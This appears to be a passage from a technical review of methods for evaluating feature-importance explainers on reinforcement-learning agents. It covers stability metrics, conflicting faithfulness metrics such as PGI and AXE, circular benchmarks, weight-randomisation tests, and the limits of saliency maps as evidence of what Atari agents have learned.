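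They therefore proposed two more metrics with the same numerator as RIS but a different denominator. Relative Representation Stability (RRS) divides by the relative change in the network's internal representation, such as the activations of a hidden layer. Relative Output Stability (ROS) divides by the change in the output logits. Since ROS needs only the outputs, it also works for a network whose internals are inaccessible.

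For the small policy and its neighbour, z rises from 0.8 to 0.83, so the ROS ratio is 0.0229/0.03 = 0.76. The RRS ratio depends on how the network computes z. If the hidden layer contains only z, the representation changes by 3.75% and the ratio is 0.61. If the hidden layer contains 3\*x1 and x2 separately, the representation changes by 2% and the ratio is 1.14. The two networks give the same output for every input, so no masking explainer could distinguish them, but its explanation would count as more stable under RRS for the first network.

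ROS divides the relative change in the explanation by the absolute change in the output, so for an agent that outputs Q-values, it depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 would also multiply the Q-values by 100. The relative change in a masking explanation would stay the same, so ROS would fall to a hundredth of its former value even though the explanation was no more stable.

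Agarwal and colleagues compared six explainers and a random baseline on three tables of personal records, using 100 people from each. SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on RRS and ROS. No explainer was completely stable, but this is a weak finding because any variation in an explanation gives a score above zero. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that RIS can't exceed RRS multiplied by a constant that reflects how sharply the hidden layer responds to the input. In their tests, this upper limit was on average 233% higher than the measured RIS, so it gives little information about the actual value.

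### XRL-Bench's stability results

Xiong and colleagues measured RIS for all their explainers. The table gives each score, with the explainer's rank in that environment in brackets. TabularSHAP and TabularLIME don't work on images.

| Method | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Lunar Lander | Dunk City Dynasty | Pong | Break Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 30.734 (4) | 11.403 (5) | 2.646 (2) | 1.023 (1) | | |
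| DeepSHAP | 21.104 (3) | 7.355 (1) | 2.623 (1) | 1.261 (3) | 0.044 (1) | 0.375 (2) |
| GradientSHAP | 18.520 (2) | 10.732 (4) | 3.134 (5) | 1.419 (5) | 5.490 (5) | 0.659 (5) |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.713 (1) | 10.339 (2) | 2.800 (3) | 1.465 (6) | 0.758 (2) | 0.109 (1) |
| SARFA | 54.193 (6) | 10.419 (3) | 6.408 (7) | 1.071 (2) | 2.291 (3) | 0.653 (4) |
| Blur method | 54.694 (7) | 11.940 (6) | 4.878 (6) | 1.357 (4) | 3.570 (4) | 0.649 (3) |
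| TabularLIME | 34.063 (5) | 14.691 (7) | 2.871 (4) | 1.901 (7) | | |

The methods' ranking changes considerably between environments. Integrated Gradients ranks sixth in Dunk City Dynasty and first in Cart Pole, while SARFA ranks second in Dunk City Dynasty and last in Lunar Lander. DeepSHAP is the most consistent, ranking between first and third in every environment.

For the tabular tasks, Xiong and colleagues rank DeepSHAP first, followed by Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, and conclude that gradient-based methods work well. This ranking depends on how one combines the results. DeepSHAP has the best average rank across the four tasks, but TabularSHAP ties with Integrated Gradients for second place. Integrated Gradients has the best average RIS, mainly because Cart Pole's scores are much larger than those of the other tasks and dominate the average. The image results are also evidence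 against a general advantage for gradient-based methods, since GradientSHAP comes last in both games.

The scores range from 0.044 for DeepSHAP in Pong to 54.7 for the blur method in Cart Pole. This gap reflects not only stability but also the scale of the features, which affects RIS as the example with u shows. Cart Pole's features also stay near zero when the agent balances well, which could bring many importance scores close to zero, where small changes would produce very large ratios.

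There is no agreed threshold for a stable explanation either. *DynSHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions of patient survival time, reports a log RIS of 3.49 on one dataset and describes its results as within the range earlier work considers stable. If that is a natural logarithm, the RIS is about 33, close to TabularLIME's score in Cart Pole. Xiong and colleagues describe the stability of perturbation-based methods as unsatisfactory.

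The formula printed in the benchmark's description omits the same-action condition, so the neighbours may include states in which the agent acts differently. The description also doesn't specify how to treat zero or negative scores. SARFA and the blur method never give negative scores in the benchmark, so a rule like DIDSR's would affect them less than the other five explainers.

The model being explained may also cause a high RIS. *DynSHAP* suggests that its high scores on that dataset may reflect an overfitted model, whose predictions change sharply whenever the input changes. To separate the effect of an agent's policy from that of the explainer, a benchmark would need to test the same explainer on several policies for the same task, but XRL-Bench has one policy per environment. TabularSHAP explains trees that imitate the agent, so its RIS measures the stability of those trees' explanations,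 regardless of how the agent's own network behaves.

*DynSHAP* also compared marginal and conditional replacement. On two of its datasets, the median log RIS was roughly three times as high with conditional replacement as with marginal replacement, probably because conditional replacement fills in missing values with fitted regressions, which add their own errors. An evaluator who preferred low RIS scores would therefore tend to choose marginal replacement, whether or not it suited the question being asked.

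### Revealing more features

Jin and colleagues' stability rate applies to explanations that select a set of features instead of scoring each one. To turn scores into a selection, one can keep the top k features. The test masks all the unselected features with zeros and records the network's output. It then reveals up to r more features and checks whether the output stays the same:

stability rate at radius r = share of all ways to reveal at most r further features that leave the output unchanged

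An explanation with a rate of 1 is "hard stable" at that radius, meaning that adding up to r features never changes the output. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the explainer LIME selected parts of a photograph that were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more parts changed the network's answer to "coral reef".

Suppose an explanation selects only x1 in the small policy's state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0). With the other features masked, z is 1.3 and the action is "right". Revealing x2, x3 or both does not change the action, so the stability rate is 1. If the explanation selects only x3, z is -0.2 and the action is "left". At radius 1, the possible additions are nothing, x1 or x2. Only x1 changes the action, so the rate is 2/3.

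The number of possible additions soon becomes too large to test them all, so Jin and colleagues sample them at random. About 740 samples are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. They also use sampling to certify hard stability. If the output stays the same in 59 random trials, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the possible additions change it. This guarantee is weaker than strict hard stability, which allows no exceptions.

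An explanation can have a perfect stability rate even if the features it selects don't explain the action. Suppose a policy goes right only if features a, b and c are all 1, and otherwise goes left. In a state where every feature is 1, it goes right. Now suppose an explanation selects only feature d, which the policy doesn't use. With the other features masked, the policy goes left, and it still goes left after any one or two of them are revealed. The stability rate at radius 2 is therefore 1, even though the original action was to go right. An evaluator should first check that the selected features reproduce the original action.

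The rate also depends on the replacement value. When zeros replaced supposedly unimportant pixels, XRL-Bench's Pong agent kept its action no more often than chance, so the starting output would mean little for a policy like that. Jin and colleagues tested their method on images and text, not on agents. They show that averaging a network's output over random masks can improve the rate, but the averaged network is a different policy from the one that acts.

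### Running the explainer again

Some explainers, including LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP, use random numbers and can give different scores for exactly the same input. RIS mixes this variation with the effect of changing the input. Conti and colleagues isolate it by leaving the input alone and repeating the explanation 50 times. For each feature, they estimate the distribution of its scores over the runs. They then compare two features by how far their distributions overlap:

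d = 1 - (area under both curves) / (area under at least one curve)

The distance d is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9. If both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation, their averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart to reach 0.9.

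Suppose three features have average scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first two are six standard deviations apart, so d is close to 1. The last two are two standard deviations apart, which gives a d of 0.81, so the explanation is 2-stable. This means the first feature reliably outranks the second, but the third might belong in second place. Conti and colleagues also propose a test that compares a selected group of features with all the rest, which would detect this.

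In tests of the measure on four tabular datasets, with a random forest as the model, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every input in two datasets and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. In the first two, SHAP used enough samples that its scores were practically identical in every run. Any explainer of this kind would eventually reach the same consistency with more samples, so the result reflects the amount of computation as well as the method.

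An explainer without randomness returns the same scores every time it is run on the same state, so there is no variation to measure. This is true of masking with zero and of a trained FastSVERL network, even if the network estimates the Shapley values inaccurately. Conti and colleagues point out that an explainer can get a perfect result by giving each feature a different arbitrary constant. They also note that a faithful explainer may do badly when two features are almost equally important, because even a little randomness can then reverse their order.

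### Variation across a dataset

Munoz and colleagues' Importance Stability measures how much a feature's share of the total importance varies from one input to the next. For feature j with average share μ and variance V,

stability of j = 1 - V/(μ\*(1 - μ))

The denominator is the largest possible variance for a share with that average. The overall score is the average over all features, and a score of 1 means that each feature's share is constant across the dataset.

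In the small policy's state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0), x1 has 79% of the total importance, ignoring signs, and x2 has the rest. In the state (0.1, -0.5, 1.0), x1's share is 36%, and x2 again has the rest. Over these two states, x1 and x2 each have a stability of 0.81, while the unused x3 again gives zero divided by zero. There is nothing wrong with the explanations, because the scores are below 1 only as a result of x1 and x2 contributing different amounts in the two states. Munoz and colleagues designed the metric to show how easy a model is to explain, and they don't claim that a score below 1 means an explanation is wrong.

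Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, instead compare inputs with the same label. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of these inputs. The similarity is 1 when two sets of SHAP scores have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. They developed the measure for text classifiers and acknowledge that noise in the explainer also affects it.

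Two states with the same action may have nothing else in common. The small policy also chooses "right" in the state (0, 1, 1), with the same probability as in (0.5, -0.5, 1.0), but in (0, 1, 1) all the support for "right" comes from x2. The cosine similarity between the two masking explanations is -0.26, although both are correct. Similarly, a Cart Pole agent may push right in one state because of the pole and in another because of the cart, so a low score would not show that the agent or its explainer was unreliable.

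### Stable explanations that are wrong

An explainer can get a perfect RIS by ignoring the state. For example, one that always returns scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the small policy has a RIS of exactly 0, even though it gives the highest score to x3, which the policy doesn't use. The correct explanation has a RIS of at least 1.14 in the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0), so anyone choosing between the two explainers on stability alone would pick the wrong one.

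A less obvious version of this mistake is to average the scores over many states and present the average as the explanation for each one. The average would be perfectly stable and might describe the policy as a whole well, but it would hide that x1 matters more in some states and x2 in others.

### Correct explanations that change suddenly

Near a decision boundary, a correct explanation may have to change sharply. Suppose an explainer gives a feature a score of 1 if masking it with zero changes the small policy's greedy action, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for two states on either side of the boundary, both with x2 = -0.5 and x3 = 1.

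| x1 | z | Greedy action | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.234 | 0.002 | right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.233 | -0.001 | left | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Changing x1 by 0.4% moves all the importance from x1 to x2. Both explanations are correct. In the first state the agent goes right because of x1, and in the second it goes left because of x2. An explainer that gave both states the same scores would be more stable but less accurate.

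The original RIS avoids this by leaving out neighbours with a different action. That makes the comparison fairer, but the metric then never tests an explanation across a boundary, where an operator may most want to know what changed the decision. XRL-Bench's formula includes any such neighbours, so it can penalise an explainer for reporting the change correctly.

An explanation can also change for good reason while the action stays the same. Suppose a vehicle brakes if the traffic light is red or if the car ahead is less than 10 metres away. The light is red and the car ahead is 10.1 metres away, so masking the light makes the vehicle stop braking. If the distance falls to 9.9 metres, either condition is enough to make the vehicle brake, so masking the light has no effect. The light's score drops from 1 to 0 even though the vehicle brakes in both cases.

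### The case for requiring stability

These objections show that a low RIS is not enough to make an explanation good, but it can still be reasonable to reject explanations that vary too much. Ortigossa and colleagues treat stability as a minimum requirement because people can't rely on an explainer that contradicts itself on the same input or similar ones. Xplique quotes a more careful version, which requires similar explanations only when both the inputs and the model's outputs are similar.

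There is evidence that common explainers fail even this version. Agarwal and colleagues cite several studies, including *Interpretation of neural networks is fragile* (2019) by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in which tiny changes to an input led to substantially different explanations. The problem is easy to reproduce by adding a ripple to the small policy:

z = 3\*x1 + x2 - 0.2 + 0.01\*sin(1000\*x1)

The ripple never changes z by more than 0.01, so the policy acts almost exactly as before. But the ripple is steep, and gradient-based explainers measure slope. In the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0), the gradient of z with respect to x1 is -5.8. If x1 rises to 0.503, the gradient becomes 12.4, while the probability of "right" changes by only 0.004. The first explanation implies that raising x1 would make the agent less likely to go right, and the second implies the opposite.

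Each gradient is the true slope at its point, but the two are useless to an operator whose sensor measures x1 only to the nearest 0.01, because the operator can't tell which one applies. Masking x1 with zero gives a score of about 0.36 in both states. SmoothGrad would also work if its noise were much wider than the ripple, because the ups and downs would cancel and leave a gradient close to 3.

This suggests basing the size of the disturbance on the sensor's actual error rather than a library's default. If the agent's action and its probabilities hardly change within that range but the explanation reverses, the operator has good reason not to act on the explanation, even if it is mathematically correct for the exact numbers the agent received.

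## Why do the evaluation metrics disagree, and which can be trusted?

A stable explanation can be wrong, so researchers mostly rely on masking metrics to choose between explainers. These metrics can contradict each other, as they did for TabularSHAP and TabularLIME in Cart Pole. This can happen even when the metrics are based on exactly the same experiment.

Two metrics can disagree because they define importance differently. For example, with the small policy z = 3\*x1 + x2 - 0.2 in the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0), masking x2 with zero raises the probability of "right" by 0.096, and masking x3 changes nothing. Suppose one explanation names x2 as the most important feature and another names x3. A metric that measures the fall in probability scores them -0.096 and 0, so it ranks the x3 explanation higher. A metric that measures the size of any change scores them 0.096 and 0, so it ranks the x2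 explanation higher. The first metric makes sense if "important" means "in favour of the action", and the second makes sense if it means "used by the policy".

### One model, three verdicts

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which each of three published metrics gives its best score to a different explanation. The model has four features, all equal to 1, and masking sets a feature to 0. With every feature visible, the model's score for its output is 20. Masking features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For each of three explanations, the table shows how the model responds when the test keeps or masks the two features it ranks highest.

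| Importance scores | Top two features | Model's score with only these two | Model's score without these two | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's importance score and the fall in the agent's score when the test masks only that feature. Lower is better, and the explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest does best. Sufficiency is better when the agent scores high with only the named features, so the explanation that names 2 and 3 does best. Comprehensiveness is better when the agent scores low without the named features, so the explanation that names 3 and 4 does best.

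The metrics disagree because they use the model's scores on different inputs. To choose between the feature pairs {2, 3} and {3, 4}, sufficiency compares the scores with only the chosen pair revealed (7 and 6), while comprehensiveness compares the scores with that pair hidden (5 and 1). These comparisons can favor different pairs even for an ordinary model like this one, where revealing a feature never lowers the score.

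Metrics can also disagree because only some of them take the size of the importance scores into account. Doubling the first explanation's scores to 24, 6, 4 and 2 gives it an infidelity of 39.5, the worst of all. Faithfulness correlation, another published metric, measures only whether the scores rise and fall with the observed changes, so the doubled scores still get a perfect 1 if it masks one feature at a time.

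### Should the use decide?

Shanklin and colleagues attribute these disagreements to differences in what the metrics compare, which response they score and how they average. For example, AIM and PGI both alter the highest-ranked features and average over k, but AIM sets the features to zero and checks whether the action changes, while PGI adds a little noise and measures how much the output changes. These differences are enough to produce opposite rankings.

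Most disagreements between evaluation metrics arguably arise because the metrics test different claims, not because of measurement error. A faithful explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of important features doesn't specify what it claims about that behaviour. It could mean that the output depends on these features, or that these features are enough to produce it. Evaluators therefore have to choose which claim to test and justify that choice by what people will use the explanation for.

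Their main example concerns US lenders, which must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice listing the two largest reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the heavy credit use had been recorded by mistake, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

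That seems to favour a metric that corrects one factor at a time, although such a metric can miss joint effects. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one doesn't remove the penalty, so the metric gives neither factor any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how to treat joint effects.

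The analysis covers only prediction models, but the same reasoning applies to agents. An engineer who wants to know which single faulty sensor could change a robot's action needs a test that alters one feature at a time. Finding a small set of sensors that is enough to run the robot requires a test that keeps a set and masks the rest.

Many disagreements arise because the metrics measure different things, but this explanation could also excuse bad metrics, since almost any calculation measures something. Shanklin and colleagues allow for real errors, accepting that some choices, such as the value that replaces a masked feature, may be part of the claim being tested in one setting and a source of measurement error in another.

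### The case against PGI

Rawal and colleagues argue that some metrics are unsuitable. Their example has two features, X1 and X2, and a model that outputs 1 when X1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (-2, 2), (-2, -2) and (2, -2). Because the model uses only X1, a correct explanation at the point (2, 2) ranks X1 above X2.

Adding noise to X2 never changes the output, so the wrong explanation gets a PGI of 0. Noise on X1 changes the output only if it lowers X1 by at least 2. The table gives the expected PGI for normally distributed noise.

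| Standard deviation of the noise | PGI of the right explanation | PGI of the wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0 |

PGI doesn't distinguish between the explanations when the noise is small. It does when the noise is large, but many of the altered points then lie outside the clusters, where the model's output may mean little. Rawal and colleagues add that an evaluator would need to know what a good explanation looks like before choosing the right amount of noise.

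The example is weaker than it first appears because PGI never prefers the wrong explanation. The tie also depends on recording a yes-or-no output, whereas OpenXAI's version of PGI uses probabilities. If the model predicted 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(-X1)), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give the right explanation a PGI of about 0.008 and the wrong one 0. The problem returns when a model is very confident: with 1/(1 + exp(-10\*X1)), the probability at X1 = 2 is so close to 1 that small noise has practically no effect.

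### Greedy policies are flat almost everywhere

Like this model, a greedy policy is flat over large regions of states, and its action changes only at their boundaries. If PGI measured changes in the greedy action, it would depend almost entirely on the states near a boundary. Suppose 2% of an agent's states are that close, and noise on the right feature changes the action there in a quarter of the draws. The average PGI would be 0.005, all of it from those states. An explainer that picked the right feature in those states and the wrong one in the other 98% would score as well as one that was right everywhere.

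XRL-Bench's noise tests seem to avoid this by recording Q-values, but a Q-value can change a lot without affecting which action the agent chooses. Setting a feature to zero moves it further than adding noise does, so it crosses decision boundaries more often, though not reliably. In Rawal and colleagues' example, setting X1 to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, and AIM scores the right explanation higher. If the threshold were -0.5 instead of 0, the model would behave the same way on nearly all the data, but setting X1 to zero would no longer change the output, and AIM would give both explanations the same score.

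### Judging by nearest neighbours

Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, predicts the model's output for each data point from its outputs for the nearest recorded points, measuring distance only on the features that the explanation ranks highest. The explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions over the dataset. At (2, 2), the nearest points on X1 come from the two clusters where the output is 1, so the prediction is right. The nearest points on X2 have an output of 0 about as often as 1, so the prediction is no better than a guess. The right explanation scores about 1 and the wrong one about 0.5, for a wide range of neighbourhood sizes.

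They also tested AXE on models altered by an existing attack to mislead LIME or SHAP. The altered models use a protected feature, sex or race, to make decisions on real records, but rely on a harmless "foil" feature on the artificial inputs that these explainers create. LIME or SHAP therefore reports the foil as most important. In ten cases from lending and criminal justice, the researchers compared explanations that named the protected feature with ones that named a foil. AXE ranked the explanation that named the protected feature higher in all ten, PGI in seven and PGU in three. In one lending case, PGI gave that explanation 0.032 and the foil explanation 0.148, while AXE gave them 1.000 and 0.680.

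PGI's seven successes overstate how well it did. In two of them, explanations that named another, unrelated feature scored higher than the honest one, and in a third they tied with it. AXE ranked the honest explanation first every time.

However, the test suits AXE because the protected feature determines the output on real records, and AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output on those records. The modified models depend on the foil when the input is artificial, so a metric that uses artificial inputs partly measures a real dependence. But an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats real applicants needs a measure of what the output depends on for real records.

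AXE has several drawbacks for agents. It can reward features that predict the action without affecting it, such as the distance on the road sign. Another problem is that recorded states come from continuous episodes. If one feature were a clock, a state's nearest neighbours on that feature would often be the moments just before and after it, when the agent usually takes the same action. AXE could then give a high score to an explanation that named the clock, even if the policy ignored it. Taking neighbours only from other episodes would reduce this problem.

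AXE is also a weaker test when an agent takes some actions much more often than others. The Flappy Bird agent does nothing in about 91% of its states, so predictions based on a large enough neighbourhood would always be "do nothing" and would be right about 91% of the time, whatever the explanation. AXE also relies on distances, which depend on the features' units and become less informative when there are many features. It is still a useful check on whether an explanation predicts familiar behaviour, but these problems mean it can't replace altering the inputs.

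### When the explainer and the metric make the same assumption

An evaluation is circular if an explainer scores best because it was built the same way as the test. Rawal and colleagues argue that many metrics based on artificial inputs have this problem. If a metric measures how well importance scores predict the model's responses to a particular set of inputs, an explainer that chooses the scores that best predict those responses wins by definition. They show that LIME wins on one such metric, and that plain gradients win when the noise becomes very small.

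Replacement values cause the same problem. Suppose the small policy's features average 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the current state is again (0.5, -0.5, 1.0). An explainer ranks x1 first if it masks with zero, but x2 first if it masks with the average, because x1 already equals its average. The table shows how much masking each explainer's top feature changes the probability of "right" in two tests. A larger change is better.

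| Explainer | Top feature | Test that masks with zero | Test that masks with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks with zero | x1 | 0.358 | 0 |
| Masks with the average | x2 | 0.096 | 0.096 |

Each explainer scores best on the test that uses its own replacement value. This can be appropriate. For example, if a broken sensor really does return zero, an explainer that masks with zero measures exactly what the engineer wants to know, and it should score best. But that score doesn't show that it would also identify the features that matter under other changes.

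Deleting pixels resembles the way masking explainers work, so Huber and colleagues tried to limit circularity in their Atari benchmark by uncovering pixels instead, but this wasn't enough. They tested two versions of SARFA, one that masks with black circles and one that blurs. The next table shows how well each version's maps restored the agent's preference for its original action, measured as that action's Q-value minus the average over all actions. Each cell gives the scores for SARFA with black circles, SARFA with blur, and a random order of pixels, in that order. Higher scores are better.

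| Game | Black fill in the test | Random fill in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 1.70 / 0.23 / 0.06 | -0.74 / 1.12 / -0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 / 0.21 / 0.07 | -0.92 / -0.40 / -0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 / 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.73 / 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 / 0.44 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 1.02 / 0.89 |

In every game, the version with black circles comes first when the test uses black and does worse than a random order when it doesn't. The scores vary widely between states, especially with the random fill, so chance may explain some of the gaps, but it probably doesn't explain the same reversal in four games.

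The benchmark is circular in another way, because Huber and colleagues chose each explainer's settings by how well they did on the uncovering test itself, using ten states picked to represent the 1,000 from Ms. Pacman. They also excluded settings that took more than three seconds per map. SARFA's best setting had a combined tuning score of 7.03 but took 12 seconds, so the benchmark used one that scored 1.46. The published ranking therefore compares explainers within that time limit.

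The results also depended on which output the test recorded. In Ms. Pacman and Frostbite, with the black fill, simple occlusion did best when the test recorded the Q-value, and SARFA did best when the test recorded the preference for the chosen action. This may be because SARFA never highlighted the in-game score in the maps the researchers looked at, while the other explainers regularly did. The score is a strong indicator of how well the game is going but gives little information about where to move next.

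Huber and colleagues attribute the disagreement between Q-values and preferences to the agents, because a Q-value combines the value of the state with the merit of the action. A user has to decide which to explain. But they suggest that the dependence on the fill may be a flaw in the explainers. This seems a sensible way to decide where Shanklin and colleagues' view applies and where Rawal and colleagues' does. The question an evaluator is asking can justify testing actions instead of values, but it can rarely justify a black fill over random noise.

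### Randomising the network's weights

Huber and colleagues also judged the maps with a test that doesn't use masking. Adebayo and colleagues developed it for image classifiers and found that some explainers' maps depended little on what the network had learned. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and working back one layer at a time. At each step, the explainer produces a new map, which the researchers compare with the map for the trained agent. If the two are still similar, the map can't depend much on what the agent learned in the randomised layers.

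They measured how similar the maps were in pixel ranking, local structure and edge direction. They repeated each comparison with one map's signs flipped and kept the higher similarity, so that maps would not count as different only because of their signs. Pairs of random maps had an average similarity below 0.04 on all three measures. The test covered 1,000 states from each of the four games.

| Explainer | Result when the weights are random |
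|---|---|
| Occlusion, RISE, SARFA | The maps change considerably |
| LIME | The maps change on two measures, but their edges stay very similar |
| Blur method | The maps change little when only the output layer is random |

LIME's result probably doesn't indicate a problem. LIME divides the screen into the same patches for every version of the network and gives each patch a single score, so the borders between patches stay in place even if the scores change.

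The blur method's result is more serious because the output layer has the most direct effect on the action. Huber and colleagues tried two changes to find the cause. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. The maps depended much more on the output layer when the method scored each region by its effect on the chosen action instead of by the squared changes for all actions.

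A short calculation suggests why the original formula has this weakness. Suppose masking a region changes the activations of the last hidden layer by Δh. The output layer multiplies this by its weights W, so the region's score is half the squared length of W·Δh. If the weights are random and independent, with an average of zero and variance σ², the expected score for m actions is

1/2 \* m \* σ² \* (squared length of Δh)

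When the output layer is randomized, the map mostly shows how strongly each region affects the hidden layer (the size of Δh). Randomizing the output layer doesn't change this effect, so the map will look like the trained agent's map if that one also largely follows the size of Δh. Such a map shows what the network responds to, but is less informative about which action the response favours.

Greydanus and colleagues applied their formula to the logits of actor-critic agents, but Huber and colleagues applied it to the Q-values of DQN agents, so the weakness may be smaller in the original setting. The weakness still independently supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that the formula mixes the chosen action with all the others.

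Weight randomisation can rule out an explainer but can't show that one is correct. An explainer that always gives the small policy's features 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 has a perfect RIS, but this test would reject it because its scores don't change with the weights. An explainer that reverses the correct ranking would pass, because it depends on the weights just as much as a correct one. A good map may also stay partly the same after randomisation, because masking an empty part of the screen with black has little effect on any network, and the earlier layers still detect the ball when only the output layer is random.

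### Agents with a known answer

The most direct test is to explain an agent whose relevant features the researchers already know. For image classifiers, researchers add artificial features that a model must use to classify the images perfectly, then check whether the explainer finds those features. Huber and colleagues point out that this is hard to do with agents because reinforcement learning has no ready-made dataset to modify, and it is unclear how an agent that plans for the long term should react to an artificial feature.

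Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert and added "hint pixels" to the screen that encoded the expert's action. This partly avoided both obstacles, making the experiment one of the better tests of an explainer on agents. However, the researchers judged the maps by eye, and the hint pixels formed a conspicuous block at the top of the screen.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer in the data from the features the model uses. A faithful explanation should report the features the model uses, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Adding a useful feature to a game is therefore not enough to create a known correct explanation, since the agent may learn to play without that feature. The hint-pixel agents could also have learned to ignore the hints.

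Beechey and Şimşek compared FastSVERL's estimates with exact Shapley values in their smaller tasks. This tests how accurately FastSVERL approximates Shapley values, but not whether Shapley values are the right explanation. In their largest game, where exact values couldn't be computed, FastSVERL gave a value of zero to slots on the board that the optimal policy doesn't need. This is encouraging, but recognising irrelevant features is easier than dividing credit among relevant ones.

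Even a policy with a known formula doesn't have a single correct set of importance scores. Rawal and colleagues criticise benchmarks that treat a linear model's weights as the correct explanation for every input. The small policy's weights of 3, 1 and 0 would always rank x1 above x2, but in the state (0.1, -0.5, 1.0) masking x2 has a larger effect than masking x1. Gradients, zero masking and Shapley values with zero as the replacement also give different scores in the same state.

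They all give x3 exactly zero, though, and an evaluator can also create a feature in a trained agent whose correct score is known to be zero. Cutting every connection from one input, as in the sepsis study's pruning, guarantees that the altered policy ignores that feature. An explainer meant to show what the policy's output depends on should then give the feature a score of zero, whatever the replacement value. Explainers that use conditional replacement are an exception, because they can give unused features nonzero scores. For other explainers, this test takes little compute, works on any network and doesn't require anyone to decide what the remaining features should score.

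## Do importance scores show why a policy acts as it does?

An explainer can pass every test described so far and still show only that the policy's output depends on certain features. People usually want to know more, and they tend to infer the rest. When a saliency map highlights the tunnel a Breakout agent has made through the bricks, a viewer may conclude that the agent has learned what a tunnel is, and that it aims the ball there to score more points.

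This reasoning goes from the output's dependence on a corner of the screen to a concept of a tunnel, and from that concept to a purpose. Either step can fail. The output might depend on that corner whether or not it contains a tunnel. The network might also recognise tunnels but use them only to estimate its return, without having one as a goal.

### What researchers have claimed

From a set of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about Atari agents, made in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted region to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40 (87%), they also proposed what the agent had learned or what strategy it was following. They ran further experiments for only three of the claims (7%), and for none of the 21 based on gradients, which were the most common kind.

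As the three exceptions show, testing a claim can take little work. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route from training. The agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent always began shooting from the left, which worked well against the usual triangle of ships. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent still began from the left and failed. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a submarine agent in Seaquest had not learned to surface for air. They ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

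Other claims are hard to test. One paper reported that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Another paper described a driving agent that "celebrates in advance", based on saliency moving from the road to the counter when the agent has nearly overtaken enough cars. Once the agent reaches its target, it gets no more rewards until the next day of the race. A counter close to zero therefore means that rewards are about to stop, which is enough to explain why the network's output depends on it.

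The same saliency map can also fit different accounts of the concepts an agent has. Nikulin and colleagues saw an agent's saliency settle on a gap in the Breakout wall, but they speculated that the agent had no concept of digging a tunnel and was just hitting where it had already hit before.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such claims in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For the tunnel, the claim would be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and that the agent therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. Written this way, the claim implies that if the tunnel were somewhere else, the agent should respond to it there.

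### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Blurring a patch of the screen changes the picture but not the game state, which includes the positions of the bricks. It tests how the network responds to a damaged picture. To test a claim about tunnels, which depends on how the bricks are arranged, an experimenter has to rearrange the bricks and let the game draw a new frame.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change.

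| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | change | same | reflecting the layout in a mirror |
| Fat-hand | change | change | change | moving the player somewhere else |

Testing whether an agent has learned a concept requires a semantics-preserving change, which alters the details of a situation in which the concept should still apply. Most masks distort the input instead. A "fat-hand" change alters more than the experimenter intended, which makes the result hard to interpret. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

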